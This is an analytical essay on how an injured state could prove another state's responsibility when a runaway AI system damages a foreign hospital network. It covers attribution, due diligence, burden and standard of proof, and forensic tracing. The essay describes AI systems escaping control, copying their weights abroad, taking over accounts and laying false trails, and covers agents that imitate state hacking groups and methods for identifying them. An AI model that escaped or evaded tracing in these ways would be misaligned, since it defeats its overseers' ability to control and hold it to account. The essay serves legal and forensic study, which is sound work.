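# Proving a state's breach and its causal role when a runaway AI system does harm abroad

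## What the harmed state has to prove

A runaway AI system is one that acts, and may copy itself, outside the control of the people who built or operate it. If one does serious damage abroad, the injured country may want to hold another government responsible, such as that of the country where a company built the system or of a country whose data centres ran the copies. Such a claim falls under the law of state responsibility, the part of international law that determines when a state has wronged another and what it then owes. Nobody wrote this law with AI in mind, but a claim about AI has to meet its rules. Courts and arbitrators developed much of it in disputes over naval mines, an occupied embassy, fumes from a smelter and ill-treated foreigners.

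Lawyers start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments (Tams 2002). They have more authority in practice than this suggests. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, treats them as a reliable restatement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

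In a hypothetical case, a company in State A loses control of a model. Of the thousand copies running, 600 are on servers in State B, 300 are in State C, and 100 are never located. The copies disable a hospital network in State D, which loses 100 million dollars. State C had received a warning 48 hours earlier and did nothing. State A is the developer state, B and C are host states, and D is the claimant state.

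State D also needs a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear the claim only if the other state has consented by treaty, by a standing declaration or for this one case.

### A wrong, and then a debt

Under Article 1, a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. Article 2 requires that the conduct count as the state's own and that it breach an international obligation that bound the state at the time. Article 12 defines a breach as conduct that falls short of what the obligation requires. Conduct includes omissions. The International Law Commission observes that states have based at least as many claims on omissions as on positive acts, and it sees no difference in principle between the two. In the case on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held Iran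 responsible for the inaction of authorities who plainly should have stepped in.

Loss is not on that list. The Commission gives the example of a treaty under which states promise to enact a uniform law. A state that never enacts it has broken the treaty, and the other parties need not show any harm. Intent is not on the list either, though a particular obligation may require it, as the ban on genocide does.

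If State D wants compensation, it has to prove that the breach caused its loss. Article 31 requires the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act, so State D must show a causal link (the "causal nexus") between the breach and the 100 million dollars. Without that link, State D could win a ruling that State C broke the law but receive no compensation.

Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. If the hospital network had stayed up by luck, State C would not have breached such a duty by doing nothing for two days, however negligent that was.

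The Articles do not list what states must do or refrain from doing. The Commission calls those obligations "primary rules" and deliberately left them to treaties and custom. The Articles supply only the "secondary rules" on what follows from breaking one. So State D has to find an obligation in a treaty or custom and prove that it bound the other state, and most of the legal difficulty in this kind of case starts with that step.

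### If the state ran the system itself

If State A's own cyber agency had run the model, State D could say that State A attacked the hospital, provided the model's acts were legally State A's acts.

That proviso is legal attribution, which is easily confused with what security engineers call "attribution". The engineers' work is better called tracing, which means establishing as fact which machine, model, operator and country a harmful act came from. Legal attribution is the rule that then makes the operator's conduct the state's own. According to Schmitt, autonomy can complicate tracing but makes legal attribution no harder than before.

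Articles 4 to 11 contain the rules. A state answers for its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services (Article 4), for other bodies that exercise governmental authority (Article 5), and for organs that another state has placed at its disposal (Article 6). It answers for them even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions (Article 7). It also answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), which is the rule State D would rely on if the company had been working on government orders. Schmitt warns that the law is somewhat ambiguous about how tight this relationship must be, aside from the difficulty of getting evidence of it. Articles 9 and 10 cover people who step in when officials are absent and insurgents who become the government, and it is hard to see how either would apply to a runaway model.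 Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, for example by announcing afterwards that it stands by what the model did.

These rules don't mention machines. The International Law Commission explains that a state can act only through people, so its conduct must consist of something a person or group did or failed to do. State A might therefore argue that once the model escaped its controls, its acts could not be attributed to anyone.

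A state probably can't avoid attribution by arguing that its AI system acted on its own. Schmitt argues that people program these systems and decide to use them. If the state makes the decision to use one, the operation is attributable to the state, and whether anybody foresaw the consequences is a question about breach. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, reaches a similar conclusion through Article 7, under which a state answers for organs that exceed their orders, so technical complexity is no excuse. Schmitt's argument seems cleaner because it doesn't treat the model as an organ that disobeyed orders. But it presupposes that somebody chose to use the model in an operation. If a model escapes from a state laboratory during a test, the only human decision is to run the test, and it is much less clear how far that decision supports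 attribution. A careful claimant would also charge State A with failing to contain the model, which is the kind of claim it would bring if a company had lost control.

On the claim that State A itself did the damage, State D has to prove, in order:

1. that copies of this model disabled the hospital network, and that they came from the system the agency ran;
2. that the agency, or whoever else ran the system, falls under one of Articles 4 to 11;
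3. that what the copies did breached an obligation State A owed to State D;
4. if it wants compensation, that the breach caused the loss, and how large the loss was.

The obvious obligation for step 3 is the duty to respect another state's sovereignty. In an October 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Tsvetelina van Benthem considers whether a breach of this duty requires intent. She wrote the post, *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, after a run of incidents in which companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In her scenario, a state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. The people who deployed the model don't know about the operation, and nobody wanted the interference or, perhaps, could have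 predicted it.

Schmitt argued in 2020 that a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to. One of his examples is an autonomous tool that a state sends to map a foreign network and that unexpectedly damages it. In his view, unintended damage of a qualifying kind is a breach even if it was unforeseeable. He also thinks an honest mistake of fact should be no excuse, because excusing it would leave the victim to bear the loss from someone else's error, though he concedes that the law on this point is unsettled. The separate ban on *intervention*, meaning coercion of another state in matters it may decide freely, does require intent in his account, because the coercing state has to be trying to take the choice away. State D would therefore struggle to show that an accident broke that rule.

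Marques would also drop intent, since it may be impossible to reconstruct when the system is opaque, but he would replace it with reasonable foreseeability. He points to Stuxnet, malware reportedly built for particular industrial control systems, which spread beyond them. He argues that the spread was foreseeable because it was an inherent risk of that sort of tool. Under both Schmitt's view and Marques's, State D needs evidence of what happened in the hospital. Marques's view also requires evidence of what State A's agency could have anticipated when it deployed the model, and that evidence is in State A.

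All this assumes that international law contains a rule of sovereignty that a state can break. In 2018 the United Kingdom's Attorney General denied that there is such a rule specific to cyber operations. Schmitt disagrees and lists France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland as states that take the opposite view. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, traced it to a trade-off in which a state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions but gives up some freedom to conduct its own.

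The states that accept the rule have not agreed how much damage breaks it. In Schmitt's reading, physical damage or injury clearly does, unless it is trivial. Short of physical damage, the prevailing view seems to be that permanent loss of function counts. So does an operation that forces the victim to replace or physically repair equipment, as when a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco hit 35,000 computers and their hard drives had to be replaced. Interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as an election or tax collection, breaks the rule even without damage, but running a hospital is probably not such a function, since private firms do it too. Routine records could therefore matter a great deal to State D, such as those showing whether its technicians reinstalled software or threw the machines away.

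### If a company lost control

In the original example, the model belonged to a private company. Unless the company was acting for the government, what its model did is not State A's conduct. State D therefore has to claim that a state failed in its own duty by doing too little to prevent or stop the harm.

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that states have duties to prevent, halt or redress harm that AI systems cause. In their view, a state that fails in these duties may be liable regardless of who caused the harm and whether any individual can be held to account. Legal attribution is then not a major obstacle, because a regulator that never inspected the laboratory and police who ignored a warning are organs of the state, so their inaction counts as the state's. The harder task for the harmed state is to prove what the other state knew and what it could have done.

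The usual standard is due diligence: a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states, which a state breaks by making too little effort and not merely because harm occurred. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, names two conditions that hold whatever legal label one prefers. The state must have power over the source of the risk, and it must be aware of the risk or anticipate it. Spelled out for State D, that becomes a longer list than before:

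1. that the system which did the damage escaped from the accused state, or ran on computers there;
2. that the accused state owed State D a duty to prevent this kind of harm;
3. that it knew of the danger, or ought to have known;
4. that it could have acted, and did less than a reasonable state in its position would have done;
5. that the harm in fact happened, as Article 14 requires;
6. for compensation, that a proper effort would have avoided the loss or some part of it.

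State D's best evidence of knowledge is against State C, which was warned but hosted only 300 of the thousand copies. A UN group of governmental experts wrote in 2021, as UNIDIR recounts, that a state has the relevant knowledge when it is aware of the wrongful activity or "has been notified in good faith", and the warning appears to meet that test. Knowledge is harder to prove against State B, which hosted 600 copies but received no warning. The same experts declined to impose a duty on states to monitor everything on their networks, and the International Court of Justice held in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 that the presence of a harmful source on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew of it. Against State A, State D needs evidence of what officials knew about the company's model and its safeguards before the escape. State D has no host to sue over the 100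 copies that nobody located.

State D need not choose just one of them, since several states can be responsible for the same injury. State C also cannot defend itself by pleading that its own statutes gave the police no power to seize servers. Under Article 3, a state's conduct can be wrongful even if its domestic law allowed or required it.

### Whether such a duty binds states in cyberspace

Step 2 on that list is disputed. In 2015 an earlier group of UN governmental experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. In 2017 the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations, concluded that customary law already imposed a binding duty of due diligence.

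Governments disagree about whether due diligence is an obligation in cyberspace. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, count Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the sceptics, and CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, adds Canada. In a 2020 statement that CCDCOE reproduces, Israel argued that due diligence seems useful in fields such as environmental law, but that the UN experts had made it the basis of a voluntary norm in the cyber context. Coco and de Souza Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence as both a principle and an obligation in their statements on digital technology.

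Coco and de Souza Dias think this is largely a quarrel over a label. International law applies to cyberspace by default, they argue, so there is no need to find a special cyber rule. They identify four sets of existing duties that demand diligent behaviour:

- not knowingly to allow one's territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights;
- to prevent and remedy significant harm across borders, even when the activity behind it is lawful;
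- to protect human rights within one's jurisdiction;
- to ensure respect for the laws of war and take precautions against the effects of attacks.

The territorial duty fits State C's case well, including the warning. Against State A, where building the model was presumably legal, State D would most naturally plead the duty about cross-border harm. The human rights and wartime duties look less useful to State D, because its patients were outside the other states' territory and were not caught up in a war.

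The "patchwork" helps a claimant because it removes the need to prove that states have accepted a new rule. Its weak point is the word "default". A sceptical government can reply that duties courts developed for mines and smelters do not apply to networks unless states agree that they do. No judgment settles the matter. State D would benefit from checking what States A and C have said in public, because a government that has called the duty binding will find it awkward to deny it in court.

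The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as Special Rapporteur, the person who prepares the reports that members debate (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2026). Her first report came out in 2026, but the work is still in progress and will not be quick. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, a speech to fellow members of the Commission that July, Oyarzábal (2026) cautioned against generalising from environmental law, where most of the detailed practice comes from, and noted that the International Law Association had discontinued its own study group because it lacked a workable method. He also asked for a closer analysis of what a state "ought to have known", arguing that better technology raises what a state can be expected to know. A court that took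 State D's case today would have to answer for itself the four questions that UNIDIR lists as open for cyberspace: the legal status of due diligence, the conduct it demands, the knowledge it presupposes and the amount of harm that triggers it.

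## Who must prove what, how firmly, and what follows when evidence is withheld

State D holds little of the evidence it needs. It has the hospital's records and whatever its investigators recovered from the damaged machines. The company's logs are in State A, and so are the files showing what officials there knew about the model. Only State C's police can say what they did in the 48 hours after the warning. If that evidence never reaches the court, the burden of proof determines which side loses as a result.

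### Who loses when the evidence is missing

Ordinarily, whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The leading modern statement of this rule is in the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which Argentina complained that Uruguay had let a pulp mill pollute the river on their border. The Court held that the rule binds both sides, so Argentina had to prove the pollution and Uruguay had to prove whatever it asserted in reply. It added that a respondent should still provide evidence it holds that could help the Court.

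Argentina also argued that the treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, and that Uruguay therefore had to show that the mill would do no significant damage. The judges rejected this, saying that precaution might affect how they read the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. *Pulp Mills* is fairly direct authority against the same argument from State D, whose lawyers would be tempted to make it because precaution is meant for uncertain and possibly severe risks.

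Argentina then lost the main part of its case because of this rule. *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River* (Cariboni, 2010) quotes the key finding, that there was "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. In Cariboni's view, the ruling showed above all how weak the rules against polluting that stretch of river were. This should worry anyone planning a claim about AI, because where no rule obliges a company to measure or report something, the evidence of a failure may never exist.

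Seven months later, in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice was more accommodating. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had arrested and expelled Diallo, a Guinean businessman, and Guinea claimed, among other things, that nobody had told him why he was under arrest. It is very hard to prove that a conversation never took place, but a public authority that followed its procedures can usually produce the paperwork. The Court said that it would be wrong to treat the ordinary rule as absolute, because the burden depends on the type of fact at issue, and it did not require Guinea to prove that Diallo had been given no reasons. Congo produced no document showing that officials had given him reasons, and it lost on that point.

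The judges qualified this by saying that a missing document proves little if officials normally perform the duty without writing anything down, or if many years have passed.

State D can use *Diallo* against State C. It alleges that State C's police did nothing for 48 hours, which is a negative fact about a public authority. A police investigation leaves records such as a case number, emails and perhaps a request to a data centre, so if State C has none of these, it is reasonable to conclude that it did nothing. The argument is weaker against State A, whose regulators are accused of never inspecting the laboratory. The lack of an inspection report is good evidence that nobody went, but State D would still have to show that State A ought to have inspected. *Diallo* does not help with that, or with proving where the copies came from, which is not a fact about anyone's official procedures.

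### How sure the judges must be

Once a court has established who must prove a fact, it must decide how sure it needs to be before accepting it. National courts have settled standards, such as "more likely than not" in most civil cases in common-law countries and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the Court's work, sets no standard of proof, and the Court has never adopted one for all its cases. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained about this in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, writing that litigants had little to guide them beyond a general agreement that graver charges need stronger evidence.

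The Court had gone further by 2007, in the case that Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia over the war of 1992 to 1995. That judgment contains two standards:

- For the charge that Serbia committed genocide, the evidence had to be "fully conclusive". The same went for proof that the killers' conduct was legally Serbia's own.
- For the charge that Serbia failed to prevent genocide or to punish it, the Court required a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

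The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica but that their acts were not attributable to Serbia. It still held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide. The different standards of proof only partly explain these outcomes, since attribution and prevention also require different facts. Still, the case is the best available precedent for State D because it shows that a state can be held responsible for failing to prevent harm even when the evidence does not establish that the harmful acts were attributable to it.

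Bosnia could also draw on the work of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which had spent years questioning witnesses and testing documents. The Court treated the findings in the tribunal's trial judgments as highly persuasive. State D would lack this help because no tribunal does such work for AI incidents.

A separate rule governs indirect evidence. Governments rarely announce that they intend to destroy a people, so a claimant alleging genocide has to infer the intent from a pattern of killings. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the Court would accept such an inference only if no other "could reasonably be drawn" from the acts. Martin (2026) recounts in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that the evidence met the Court's requirements only for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case, and not at all in the Croatian one. He complains that the public debate confuses the standard of proof,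 the rule of inference and the meaning of intent. The distinction matters to State D because its due diligence claim requires no proof of intent but will require many inferences about what officials knew.

### What the Myanmar judgment changed

In May, the international law blog Opinio Juris (2026) described these two tests as structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare. On 19 November 2026, the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in a case brought by The Gambia. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) reported that the Court had never before condemned a state for this crime.

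Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), finds that in reaching that result the judges formally kept both the high standard of proof and the strict rule of inference. They repeated that genocide requires "fully conclusive" evidence and that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is. Milanovic considers that formula to have been indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt in the Bosnian and Croatian cases.

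The Court applied the standard of proof to each allegation separately. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide keyed to the judgment's paragraphs, the Court was "fully convinced" of the intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya population, but held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved measures to prevent births, one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged. The Court also found that Myanmar broke its duty to prevent genocide because it did nothing to hold back civilians who joined the attacks.

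The dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation for what the soldiers did. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that all the judges accepted that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims, so another motive does not by itself defeat the claim. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Milanovic thinks the majority assessed the evidence much more flexibly than the Court had before. He sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority kept the old tests in form while loosening them in practice, but he considers the result legitimate on the whole.

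The Court's treatment of outside investigators may be the most useful part for State D. A UN fact-finding mission had worked to a lower standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", which the Court said called for some caution. It still found the mission's methods rigorous and its work more credible on the whole than similar sources the Court had used before. It gave considerable weight to reports from a second UN body, which gathered evidence to the criminal standard. An independent body's report on an AI incident could therefore strongly support a claim, provided the investigators set out their methods and say how sure they are.

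### Where a claim about AI would fall

How much proof State D needs depends on the gravity of what it alleges. Milanovic expects the high standard to cover war crimes and crimes against humanity as well as genocide, although he notes that Judge Charlesworth sees this differently. If State D alleges that State A's cyber agency deliberately attacked a hospital, it should expect to need close to fully conclusive evidence, including on attribution. An allegation that State A's regulators were careless is much less grave.

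The Bosnian case gives a rough upper limit on the standard of proof for a state accused of careless regulation. The Court required "a high level of certainty" to prove a failure to prevent genocide, and failing to prevent a software accident is a less serious charge. But the standard may not be much lower, because in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute about ordinary industrial pollution, the Court still pointed to the lack of "conclusive evidence" on due diligence. The standard is most likely close to what common-law lawyers call clear and convincing evidence, which is well above "more likely than not" and below the criminal standard. That is a guess, and the Court might well decide the case without naming any standard.

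The *Oil Platforms* case shows how that can affect tracing. The United States had attacked Iranian oil installations and pleaded self-defence, partly because a mine had damaged one of its warships, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. It therefore had to prove that Iran laid the mine. Searchers had found other mines moored in the same area, with serial numbers matching those on known Iranian mines. The Court called this evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, given that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

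The same problem could arise with AI if investigators found files on the hospital's servers that matched the company's model. They could tell which model it was, but not whether the copy had escaped from the company or a thief had taken it and set it running from somewhere else.

The Court has required less proof of the size of a loss. When it assessed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2022, it said that the standard of proof was higher for responsibility than for reparation, where some flexibility was needed. If State D proves the breach and the causal link, gaps in the hospital's accounts probably won't defeat the claim.

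### Getting records out of the other state

The Court can look for evidence itself. Under Article 49 of its Statute, it may call on the parties to produce any document or supply any explanation. Article 62 of its Rules allows it to do so at any time and to seek other information itself. Under Article 50 of the Statute, it may commission an inquiry or an expert opinion from any person or body it chooses.

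Unlike a subpoena, none of these carries a penalty for refusal. If a state refuses a request under Article 49, the Statute provides only that the Court takes formal note of the refusal, whereas a national judge can fine or jail a litigant who ignores an order for documents.

The company that holds the logs isn't a party to the case, and when the Court wants evidence from inside a country, Article 44 has it apply to that country's government. State A could reply that the logs belong to a private firm and that its own law gives it no power to seize them. Domestic law doesn't excuse the breach of an international obligation, but in *Pulp Mills* the Court stated only a mild expectation that a respondent will share what is "in its possession", and it is doubtful that this covers a company's servers.

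Expert inquiries look more promising. State D's engineers and State A's engineers would presumably disagree about whether the recovered files came from the company's model, and judges could not settle this themselves. The Court has appointed its own experts only a handful of times, including in the *Corfu Channel* case, Costa Rica and Nicaragua's maritime boundary dispute, and Congo's claim for reparation against Uganda. It appointed none in *Pulp Mills*, and two judges, Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma, dissented largely for that reason. They argued that a court without scientific training needs its own experts to weigh rival scientific reports properly. That criticism would apply more strongly to a dispute over the internals of an AI system.

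Experts could also ease State A's worries about secrecy by examining the model on the company's premises instead of taking a copy away. This would protect secrecy only partly, because the Court's Rules entitle both parties to see the experts' report and comment on it.

### When a state refuses

The strongest response to a party's refusal to produce a document is an adverse inference, in which the court concludes that the party is withholding the document because it would hurt that party's case. Arbitrators often draw this inference, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body confirmed in 1999 that trade panels may draw it too. The International Court of Justice has hardly ever drawn it openly, and has passed up two good opportunities to do so.

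In *Corfu Channel*, the first contentious case before the International Court of Justice, Albania argued that British warships had sailed through the strait in October 1946 to put pressure on it, so their passage was not "innocent" under the law of the sea. The Court asked Britain for the ships' naval orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders. The Court held that it could not draw from this refusal any conclusion different from the one that the actual events supported. It looked at how the ships had behaved and found the passage innocent.

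The Bosnian case went the same way, with more at stake. Bosnia wanted the minutes of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, which directed the army. Serbia had supplied copies with passages blacked out, saying that the missing parts were military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to demand clean copies. The Court declined, saying that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, particularly from the criminal tribunal's records. It added that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions, but the judgment does not state any.

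Al-Khasawneh, then the Court's Vice-President, dissented. He argued that the missing passages could reasonably be expected to help answer the central questions in the case, intent and attribution. He said that after noting the refusal, the Court should have either shifted the burden to Serbia or been readier to infer facts against it. His objection seems right, because plentiful evidence on other points could not replace evidence on these, and Serbia faced no visible consequence for the redactions.

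In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice discussed non-co-operation under the heading of evidential weight, next to witness statements and UN reports, and dealt with the burden of proof in a single separate paragraph. That arrangement suggests that the judges think obstruction affects how they read the rest of the evidence, but does not oblige the obstructing state to prove its innocence.

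In an AI case, State A would probably refuse on security grounds, as Britain and Serbia did. It might say that the company's logs reveal unpatched weaknesses in other systems, or details of the model that a rival government would like to have. Both claims could be true, which makes it harder to infer that State A is hiding something. A court might therefore ask for a redacted copy with an explanation of each redaction, or send its own expert to read the original, and draw that inference only if State A refused those requests too.

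### Whether to shift the burden

Since the tools are weak, some lawyers would go further and make the state that holds the evidence prove that it did nothing wrong. Human rights courts have partly done this. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), about a student whom state agents had made disappear, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a government cannot defend itself by pointing to the lack of evidence that only it could supply. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Salman v. Turkey* (2000) that when someone dies in custody, the authorities must give a satisfactory and convincing explanation, because the events lie largely within their exclusive knowledge. In 2012 it applied this reasoning to secret detention, in the case of Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who said that Macedonian agents had seized him and handed him to the CIA. The court found his account well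 enough supported that the Macedonian government had to rebut it, and the government could not.

These courts kept a high standard of proof. The European Court still describes its standard as proof beyond reasonable doubt, which strong and consistent inferences can satisfy. *Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, a practitioner's handbook from the World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT), lists both the duty to account for injuries in custody and the duty to help the court establish the facts under the burden of proof.

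The case for doing the same with AI rests mostly on incentives. If State A loses nothing by withholding the logs, it will withhold them whenever they are damaging, and it has little reason to make companies keep them. The approach also has support outside human rights law. In the *Parker* case of 1926, a claims commission set up by the United States and Mexico held that both governments had to co-operate in bringing out the facts. Once a claimant had made a plausible case, a government that held the evidence and stayed silent could not insist on more proof. In 2022 the Court itself placed a burden of proof on Uganda over the causes of injuries in territory Uganda had occupied.

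The analogy with custody has an obvious weakness, because police control nearly everything that happens to someone in a cell, while State B does not control what runs on private servers within its borders. It may not have known that 600 copies of a foreign model were running there. Requiring it to prove that it did not know would demand the kind of negative proof that Guinea did not have to give in *Diallo*. Only governments that monitor everything on their networks could meet this burden, and the UN's experts declined to require such monitoring.

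Marco Roscini opposes reversing the burden of proof in *Evidentiary Issues in International Disputes Related to State Responsibility for Cyber Operations* (2015), one of the fuller studies of proof in cyber disputes. He accepts that evidence is hard to get, but denies that this justifies moving the burden or lowering the standard. Demanding standards protect the accused state from false attribution, a danger he considers especially serious online because attackers can disguise their addresses or work through other people's machines. A capable AI system could do this too, perhaps without being told to. If the burden were on the state where the trail ends, the system or someone who stole it could choose which state had to disprove its responsibility by laying a false trail.

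Another objection is practical, since a state can withdraw its consent to the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it. A rule that presumed governments at fault for accidents caused by other people's software might lead states to do the same, and State D could then have no court in which to bring its stronger claim.

Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates the legal burden of proof from the practical pressure on a respondent to answer. Just Security drew this distinction when Myanmar complained that The Gambia was trying to make it disprove genocidal intent. According to the analysis, Myanmar had no legal burden to disprove anything, but it faced a tactical choice between explaining why the evidence did not support an inference of intent and accepting a higher risk that the Court would draw one. Similarly,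 when a court draws an adverse inference, State D still has to prove its case, but the court treats State A's silence as part of the proof.

The European Union has written something like this into its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which expressly treats software, AI systems included, as a product. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the Directive makes that easier in several steps:

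1. If the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, particularly because of technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant has shown that they are likely.

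The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 rules, which have no such presumptions. State D could not sue under the new Directive, because only individuals can claim and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A patient injured when the hospital network failed might be able to sue. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created similar presumptions for claims based on fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025.

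Under the Directive, a claimant must present a plausible case before a court can order disclosure, and only a refusal to disclose leads directly to a presumption. The Court could adopt much of this sequence without new treaty language, since Article 49 already lets it ask for documents and nothing in the Statute forbids it to draw conclusions from a refusal. State C would then have to produce its police records for the 48 hours after the warning, or the judges would conclude that the police had done nothing. State B would face much less risk, because without a warning or some other sign that State B knew, State D has no plausible case against it.

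## Tracing a harmful act to a model, an operator and a country

Before State D can accuse anyone, its investigators have to trace the harm from a disabled hospital computer to a government. They usually start with traces on the damaged machines and work back to the server that sent the traffic, the account that rented the server, the model running on it, the company that built the model and that company's country. A different party holds the evidence at nearly every step, and a mistake at one step carries through to the later ones. If investigators were 90% sure of each of the five identifications, from server to country, and the chances of error were independent, they would be only 59% sure of the whole chain.

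A claim against a host state, such as State C, requires less tracing. State D has to find the servers and show that the copies ran on them, but it hardly matters who built the model. Only the claim against State A requires State D to match the copies to a particular company's model, and making that match accounts for most of the technical difficulty.

### From the hospital to a server

The hospital holds the first evidence: records of logins and commands, files that the intruder left behind, and the network addresses that connected to its machines. These show what happened and when, but an intruder with an administrator's rights can delete or rewrite them. Some systems make tampering detectable by linking log entries mathematically, so that an altered entry no longer matches those around it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating AI agents, points out that such logs can prove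 that the surviving entries are unaltered but never that the record is complete. State D could therefore still not know what the system had failed to record.

Behaviour can help show whether an AI agent or a person carried out an act. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished seven AI browsing agents from human users and from one another. An agent's methods are much weaker evidence of who sent it, because they can be imitated. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate the methods of known state-linked hacking groups, and judged the imitations close enough to mislead investigators.

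The next evidence is usually at a hosting company. Its records can show which customer's machine was using a given network address at a given minute, and so which machine sent the traffic. They don't show that the attack began there, because the machine may only have relayed the traffic. To trace the traffic beyond a relay, investigators need the relay's connection records, which may be in another country or may never have existed. Those records may only lead to a second relay.

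The size of a leading model helps a little with tracing, because a model that large needs expensive specialised chips to run at a useful speed. A cheap server without them was probably only a relay. But a copy can transfer itself to another data centre. If the hosting company then wipes the old machine for its next customer, the billing records may show that someone used the chips but not what ran on them. Some of the 100 copies that State D never located could have disappeared this way.

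### From the server to an account

The hosting company also knows which account rented the machine, how the customer paid and where the logins came from. These records alone don't prove that the named customer was responsible. Someone may have stolen the account or opened it with false papers, or a runaway system could have taken it over without any person's help, in which case the named customer would be another victim.

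There may be a second account to look for. Many agents don't carry their own model with them. They send each request to a model on a company's servers, and the company logs the request against a paying customer. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe how this splits the evidence. The victim sees the agent's actions and traffic, the company sees the requests and the account, and neither can connect the two alone. Their proposed remedy has three steps:

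1. An authority acting for the victim plants something distinctive, such as an invented reference code, in a message or web page that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read it and asks the company to search its logs around that time.
3. If the agent passed the code on to the model, the search finds the account.

Exact codes worked almost every time when the operator was not trying to hide. An operator who rewrites all incoming text would destroy the codes, so against such operators the researchers plant combinations of features that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood and choice of topic.

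State D would have to do this while the agent was still active, and the method does not cover models that operators run on their own machines. The same distinction matters for runaway systems. An agent that breaks out of a test but still depends on the company's servers leaves a detailed record in the company's logs. But a model that has copied its weights (the numbers that make it up) to a data centre in State B no longer needs to contact the company, so the company's record may end with the escape.

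If police seize the machine a copy ran on, they may also learn why it acted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, reports that investigators can often follow the session records from a user's request through the agent's reasoning to the action. This matters to State D because if a person ordered the attack, the system was a tool and not a runaway. The reconstruction has gaps, however. *HANSARD* notes that no identity standard in production use traces an agent's authority back to the person who first granted it.

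### Recognising a model from its behaviour

Investigators who have no copy of the model to examine can try to identify it from what it wrote and did. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services holding credentials that an attacking agent would want. To get them, the agent had to name its model and write short texts, such as a log entry or a risk assessment. The researchers accepted the first plausible name. If the agent gave none, they compared how often short sequences of letters appeared in its writing and in samples from known models.

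With 15 candidate models, the combined method identified the right one 90% to 92% of the time on two decoys. Using writing style alone identified it between 36% and 54% of the time, depending on the decoy and on whether the agent was doing a familiar task with familiar software. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so using style alone is far better than chance but far too unreliable to support a claim.

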